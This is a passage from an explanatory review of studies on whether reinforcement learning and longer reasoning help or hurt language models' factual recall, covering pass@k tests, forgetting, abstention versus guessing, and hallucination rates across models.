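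| Condition of the fact | p | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable retrieval | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval that nearly always fails | 2% | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Almost out of reach | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| Lost, with no lucky guesses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If training lowers a model's score when it gets one attempt at each question but not when it gets 256, the model probably still has the facts. If the score with 256 attempts also falls, the model may have lost them.

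Lucky guesses complicate this test. If a museum could have opened in any of 100 equally plausible years, a model guessing at random would name the right one at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model with a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still fail 128 times in a row about 8% of the time.

Another approach is to look for the fact inside the model. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose pretraining text is public, on multiple-choice questions about material confirmed to be in that text. For rare facts, small classifiers applied to the models' internal activity scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap was smaller in larger models. This suggests that models store rare facts they often fail to produce, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because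 the classifiers and the models perform different tasks.

### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning could close this kind of gap. They used GRPO to train three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A larger model graded the answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The prompt asked for a single entity, as concisely as possible, and the models wrote no reasoning, so better reasoning can't explain any improvement.

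The Natural Questions training set had 10,000 questions. Each model went through it eight times, writing five answers to each question on each pass. Yang and colleagues then removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question (310 of the 3,610 for Natural Questions), so a model could not raise its score on the rest by memorizing training answers.

They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer the correct answer to its own most common wrong one. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote five answers to each question, trained on one of the correct ones, and repeated the process with its updated weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

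| Test | Model | Before | SFT | DPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Natural Questions | OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| SimpleQA | OLMo 2 7B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
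| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 13 to 16 points, far more than any other method. It also added 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA and 5 to 8 on PopQA. Its advantage over other methods was much smaller on PopQA, where the best alternative came within two points for every model. Larger models also improved on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

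### Where the extra correct answers came from

Yang and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly at least once in k attempts (pass@k), before and after training, with k up to 256. On Natural Questions, the trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially towards 256 attempts, so the original models could already produce many of these answers, though rarely, and training made those answers more likely.

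Sampling 32 answers from an original model and picking the most common one barely improved on its usual accuracy. The right answer was among those the model could give, but a wrong one was usually more common. Reinforcement learning changed which answer the model gave most often.

To see which errors training fixed, Yang and colleagues took the questions each original model got wrong and had that model try each one 128 more times. When the original model gave the correct answer in 9 to 16 of those attempts, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. When the original was correct in at least 65 attempts, the trained model was right about 84% of the time. Even when the original never gave the correct answer, the trained model was right 6% to 13% of the time. Yang and colleagues think the original model's weights already encoded some of these facts, although a few of the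 correct answers could be lucky guesses.

Hard training questions were also the most useful. Questions that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all five answers to an easy question are right, but a rare correct answer to a hard question has a large effect.

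The lack of improvement on SimpleQA partly fits this account. The models started at about 4% accuracy, so at least 80% of the groups of five answers would have contained no correct answer, leaving few for training to reinforce. But training on the other question sets, where correct answers were common, didn't help much on SimpleQA either. It's more likely that models this small never stored most of those facts during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can't retrieve them.

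### Better recall and more guessing

Some of the measured improvement comes from the form of the answers. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge model accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, an increase of 14. The human annotators accepted 56 and 64, an increase of 8. The judge had rejected more correct answers before training, perhaps because the models phrased them less clearly. These samples are small, but they suggest that recall did improve, though by less than the main table shows.

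In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that the form of the answers had a larger effect on the measured gain. They trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning and let it reason before answering. The share of answers that exactly matched a reference rose by 27 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When a second model first extracted the answer from each response, the share rose by only 10 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. With extraction, the score rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA increase could be due to chance.

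Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on its own correct reasoning traces helped less, raising its TriviaQA score to 63.8%. Ma and Hewitt could not see consistently better reasoning in the traces after reinforcement learning. The trained model often just reached the right answer sooner.

Neither study counted abstentions, so neither shows how the guessing rate changed. Yang and colleagues prompted the models for an entity, and their judge marked every response correct or incorrect. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, training with the same kind of reward raised two of these models' accuracy on Natural Questions by similar amounts, and both models stopped abstaining. Training can therefore improve a model's recall and make it guess more at the same time, which would produce the combination seen in o3.

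Better recall also doesn't mean a model can recognize which facts it lacks. Ye and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models to judge their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model judged correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training text, but only 53% to 55% of the time on events after its release. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on the later events, but its scores are close to what it would get by rejecting nearly all its answers.

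### Does reinforcement learning forget less than fine-tuning?

Yang and colleagues trained on facts, but developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code. Training on mathematics and code could damage unrelated knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned from example answers and others through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then tested each copy on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Among copies equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained on example answers lost much more. The difference was greatest for copies trained on mathematics.

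Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so training mostly changes how likely it is to give responses it might already have written. Fine-tuning can train it to produce text it would hardly ever have written.

They trained a small network to recognize both digits and clothes, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. For example, when shown an 8, the network might initially give a probability of 0.4 to "8", 0.1 to "2" and 0.5 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can remove the probability on odd digits and keep the ratio between the other two, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning on examples that always say "2" moves all the probability to "2". Both networks now always label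 this image correctly, but the fine-tuned one has moved further from the original predictions, with a reverse KL divergence of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for reinforcement learning.

In this small network, forward KL divergence between the original and trained predictions on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when its examples were close to the original predictions. When the labels were as close as possible to those predictions, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training text is from what the model would have written, which is a reason to expect more forgetting when a student learns from another model's traces.

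Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own responses limited forgetting, even when they reinforced only correct answers and ignored wrong ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a model only on its own correct answers, using rejection fine-tuning, but this improved recall much less than GRPO did. Penalizing wrong answers may therefore help a model retrieve facts but not be necessary to preserve them.

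### Do larger weight changes mean more forgetting?

Yao and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation by measuring how far the weights of four reasoning models had moved from those of their base models. The table shows the average change per weight relative to DeepMath-Zero, next to the changes in accuracy.

| Model | Training | Weight change (DeepMath-Zero = 1) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
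| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 1 | −20.1 points | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT-only | about 40 | +1.7 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT-only | about 80 | −5.7 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | about 290 | +2.7 | +0.6 |

DeepMath-Zero's weights changed least and it lost the most accuracy on TriviaQA, while GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed most and it lost none. Yao and colleagues reasonably infer that the amount of weight change alone can't explain hallucination. But in their conclusion they write that RL-only and SFT-only training reduces the volume of weight updates and that this may explain the hallucination, even though their discussion had rejected any simple link. A comparison of four models that differ in size and family could not establish such a link.

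The table doesn't rule out forgetting either, because the size of a weight change is a poor measure of it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, the total absolute change in the weights accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting. The effect also depends on which weights change, so a small change can disrupt more answers than a large one. Measuring the KL divergence between each model and its base would have been a better test.

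### Factual recall before and after reasoning training

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation on the same mathematics problems. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and fine-tuned two others on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. One of these two learned from solutions generated with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, and the other from solutions generated with it off.

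On four tests that need little reasoning, the base model averaged 45.7%. The average rose to 53.2% after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% and 29.0% in two fine-tuned copies. The tests covered reading comprehension, common sense about time, instruction following and HaluEval, none of which measures recall of obscure facts. The fine-tuned copies scored 2% and 3% on HaluEval, and their instruction-following scores fell by more than 25 points, so many of their failures were probably unusable responses rather than lost knowledge.

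Multiple-choice exams give a steadier but less sensitive measure of factual knowledge. In *Tulu 3* (2024), reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction following barely changed MMLU scores, which fell from 68.7% to 68.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.3% to 83.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. However, the training was light, and recognizing an answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

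DeepSeek published SimpleQA scores for each stage of R1's training, and these measure recall directly. Its results on a Chinese version of the test are a useful check on those scores.

| Stage of R1's training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| After the first fine-tuning | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| After the second fine-tuning | 24.9% | 66.9% |
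| After the second round of reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 63.7% |

The rise from 17.8% to 28.2% is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model still stored facts it failed to give. DeepSeek's reasoning problems covered mathematics, code, science and logic, so they probably contained few answers to SimpleQA questions. A reward of 1 or 0 also cannot teach a model an answer that it never writes.

More frequent guessing can hardly explain the rise. Even if the fine-tuned model had abstained on every question it failed, about one in eight of the new guesses would need to be right to produce it. For o4-mini, the figure was about one in 25.

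The later stages are less consistent. The second fine-tuning lowered the English score and raised the Chinese one, while the second round of reinforcement learning raised English and lowered Chinese. That round also rewarded harmlessness, so more frequent refusals might explain the drop in Chinese. DeepSeek reports only the share of correct answers, which isn't enough to confirm this.

The main evidence that reinforcement learning erases facts is DeepMath-Zero's 20-point loss on TriviaQA. Repetitive loops and contradictory answers could explain up to 12 of those points, and the example questions in the prompt may have caused further errors. To help show whether the remaining loss is forgetting, researchers could measure pass@k by having DeepMath-Zero and its base model answer each question 256 times without reasoning, counting abstentions separately. If the two models scored about the same,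 DeepMath-Zero would still contain the facts, and the problem would be in how it retrieves or reports them.

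## Does thinking longer at answer time cause the errors?

A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in its extra training and in the long trace it writes before answering. The trace could cause errors by itself, for instance if the model makes a doubtful guess and invents more support for it as the trace gets longer.

Many newer models let users turn thinking on or off, and some also let them limit its length. Neither setting changes the weights, so the model has the same stored facts either way. Comparing error rates across these settings therefore rules out size and pretraining as explanations for any difference, and partly rules out later training.

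### One model with thinking on and off

A small gain in accuracy from thinking can be the net result of larger changes in both directions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to each TriviaQA question with and without thinking. Thinking corrected Qwen3-32B's answers to 10.2% of the questions and made its answers to 6.3% wrong, a net gain of about four points, the same as Yao and colleagues found for that model on TriviaQA. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.7% and 7.5%.

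Some answers that were right without a trace and wrong with one, from the same weights, would probably also have changed if the model had tried again in the same mode, so the trace didn't cause every such error. But the traces behind these errors often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with a form of GRPO that puts responses with and without thinking in the same group, so that a trace gets less credit when answering directly does better.

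In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. The table shows their results for six models on 800 SimpleQA questions, with thinking off before the arrow and on after it. The guessing rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
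| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 0.97 → 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 0.33 → 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 0.80 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 0.51 → 0.34 |

Thinking lowered the guessing rate in four models and raised it in two. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed in much the same way as OpenAI's models did between o1 and o3 on PersonQA, with 10 points more correct answers and 19 points more wrong ones. Switching on thinking can therefore produce that pattern without any change in the weights. GPT-5 shows that it doesn't have to, since its accuracy doubled while its wrong answers fell. (The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain, because its prompt in thinking mode also told it to use its whole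 reasoning budget.)

Thinking can also make a model misuse or invent tools more often. Yin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 296 requests for which the only available tool was irrelevant. The model used that tool or invented one in 36.2% of cases with thinking off and 56.8% with thinking on. With no tool available, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%. Qwen3-32B's rates rose from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool and from 5.1% to 8.8% with none. All of these increases except the first could be due to chance.

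### Longer thinking and the readiness to answer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues left thinking turned on and varied its length. They tested 14 reasoning models, without search or other tools, on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. To lengthen the thinking, they raised the model's effort setting or token limit, or added "Wait" whenever it tried to stop reasoning, depending on the model. They told most of the models to answer only if sure.

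Only two of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, became consistently more accurate with longer thinking, and only Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B consistently hallucinated less. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The Gemini models improved partly because the lowest token limits had cut off their reasoning before they reached an answer.

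Most of the changes in hallucination came from how often the models answered instead of abstaining. At high effort, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had abstained on at low effort. Grok-3 mini's improvement also came mostly from abstention, which accounted for 93% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong.

The traces suggest how longer thinking leads a model to guess instead of abstaining. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first writes that a researcher received an honor "maybe in 2005", then makes up supporting details and becomes "fairly sure" of the date. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

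They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort traces are on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appears after more words in them.

Using more computation doesn't always make a model guess more. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question 15 separate times and took the most common response. Wrong answers fell in all five, by 8 points in GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because the models abstained instead. Invented answers probably vary between attempts and so split the vote, whereas in a single long trace the model can keep building on its first guess.

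Longer thinking doesn't seem to help a model notice missing information either. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of s1.1, one of the distilled models, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy on answerable problems rose with the limit. On unanswerable problems, abstention stayed flat in one test and fell in another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same trend, but results for o1's effort settings were mixed.

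These models often express doubt in their traces, but that doubt is an unreliable signal. When the researchers judged the traces along with the answers, they also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to question its own work.

On another test, gpt-oss-20b abstained more often when it thought longer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist but have plausible names, such as the Dock Hill miners' strike. gpt-oss-20b failed to abstain 49% of the time at low effort and 36% at medium, averaged over four kinds of question about invented terms and four about invented places, events and works. Part of the drop may be an artifact, because Jung and Gonen counted only responses that reached an answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before reaching one.

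The results may also differ because models guess more about real but obscure things than about invented ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that models abstained more often on invented artworks and research papers than on little-known real ones. They suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real paper, which is enough to encourage a guess, but nothing about an invented one. The effect of thinking varied here too, as GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking on, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less.

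### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer thinking adds so little accuracy. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training text, and nothing else the model learned gives a clue. However long the reasoning trace is, it comes from the same weights, so it can't add evidence about the date, and all 365 dates remain equally likely.

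This is an example of the data-processing inequality. If A is the correct answer, M is the trained model and R is its response, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A related result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers,

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

For the birthday, I(A; M) is 0 and log₂ 365 is about 8.5, so accuracy can't exceed 12%. This limit is loose, since a random guess would be right only 0.3% of the time. If a model answers 90% of such questions, at most 12% of the total can be right, so at least 78% must be wrong. Longer thinking can lower that minimum only by making the model abstain more.

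The theorem doesn't show how many questions in a real test are like this. When accuracy stays flat, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the model may be failing to retrieve it.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions and found that the effect of more reasoning depended on whether the model had a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. But a search tool brings in new information, so this comparison can't show whether thinking helps a model reach facts it already has.

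### Facts that thinking helps retrieve

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B each question 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off. Thinking made the models more likely to give the right answer at least once in a given number of attempts, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, one of the two tests used, ask for a single fact, so they require little reasoning.

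Some of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the trace contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% with this filler, close to the 27.9% they report for ordinary traces. Adding filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and hurt accuracy after that.

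Related facts also help the model recall the one it needs. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

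But the model can invent these related facts too. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They fitted a line with a slope of 0.84, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts make no difference. Some of the rates come from only ten traces, and this random noise would also push the slope below 1, so the true effect may be smaller.

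Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, help reconcile these gains with the theoretical limit. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without thinking.

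In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall without it. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that they didn't seem to have stored. The models may have stored some of these recovered facts after all, and may have inferred or guessed others.

This could explain why some thinking helps but longer thinking adds little. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with an average of 477 tokens of reasoning. A short trace may be enough for the model to recall most of the facts it can. The remaining questions would then mostly be ones it can't answer, and further reasoning would mainly affect whether it guesses. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained no accuracy on SimpleQA from the first few hundred tokens, probably because models that small have stored few of the facts it tests.

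### More claims, more chances of error

A model can also produce more false statements simply by writing longer answers. If each claim independently has a probability e of being false, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty has a 64% chance. OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall points to this effect. On a short-answer test, though, a model can add claims only by answering more questions, which the guessing rate already measures.

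Fan and colleagues measured the effect in longer answers. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. Models have to cite sources. For every subject except programming, a judge model checks up to five claims per response and counts a claim as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

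Larger models hallucinated less, with average rates of 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Thinking lowered the rate to 64.8% in GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% in GPT-5.2. The table shows how effort affected the answers to legal questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
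| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

When Opus 4.5 went from low to high effort, its hallucination rate fell slightly, but its number of false claims rose by 19%. The real increase is probably larger, because the judge checked at most five claims per response. With thinking on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell enough that its number of false claims fell too.

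DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode had an average hallucination rate of 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for its chat mode. The reasoning mode did slightly better in law, research and medicine, and the whole increase came from programming, where its rate was 74.6% against 67.8%. Fan and colleagues counted an entire programming response as hallucinated if it contained even one invented package, import or function call, so longer programs could explain the increase even if each line of code was just as reliable.

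The claims a model adds to a longer answer may also be less reliable than the rest. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, an earlier paper (2025) by Zhao, Hooi, Ng and a colleague, considers three possible reasons. Early errors may lead to later ones, accuracy may be harder to maintain over a long text, or the model may use its most reliable facts first. Fan and colleagues found some support for the first reason, since 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation.

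### What switching thinking off cannot undo

Turning thinking off doesn't restore the model that existed before reasoning training. The full difference between a reasoning model and its predecessor has two parts:

total change = (reasoning model with thinking off − predecessor) + (thinking on − thinking off)

Tests that switch thinking on and off measure only the effect of thinking at answer time. If reasoning training made a model guess more in both modes equally, switching thinking on would not change how often it guesses, even though the training had caused the increase. If the model guesses more with thinking on, the training could still be responsible, because it taught the model what to write in a trace and when to stop.

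Developers also train models to answer with thinking off, and this training may change how cautious the models are in that mode. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 58% of the SimpleQA questions that Zhao and colleagues used. Thinking may have made the model more willing to guess, or its training may have made it unusually cautious with thinking off.

Gekhman and colleagues partly controlled for this by keeping thinking mode on and comparing a single "Let me think." with many repetitions of it. The longer filler produced more correct answers, so extra computation helps recall even when the mode stays the same. But they didn't count abstentions, so the experiment can't show whether length alone makes a model guess more.

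The effect of thinking probably also depends on what developers train models to think about. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but didn't help in mathematics. They suspect that reinforcement learning has already taught these models to reason well when doing mathematics but not when recalling facts. A model trained to use its reasoning trace to check what it remembers, and to abstain when the check fails, might respond very differently to a larger thinking budget.
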